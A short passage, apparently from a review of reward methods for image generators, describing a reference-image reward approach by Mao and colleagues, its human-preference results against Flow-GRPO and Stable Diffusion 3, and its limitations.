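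Mao and colleagues also use DINO to compare generated pictures with the references in more detail than a single preference score allows. People preferred the new method's pictures to those of Flow-GRPO and of Stable Diffusion 3 before training in around 70 per cent of comparisons on image quality and aesthetics. Unlike most of the human studies above, this one included the original model, so it is direct evidence that people liked the pictures better after training.

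The method's reward reflects the taste of whoever chose the reference images, rather than that of the annotators behind a preference score. A narrow set of references would push the generator toward a narrow style. The trainer also has to collect those images and keep training a second network alongside the generator.
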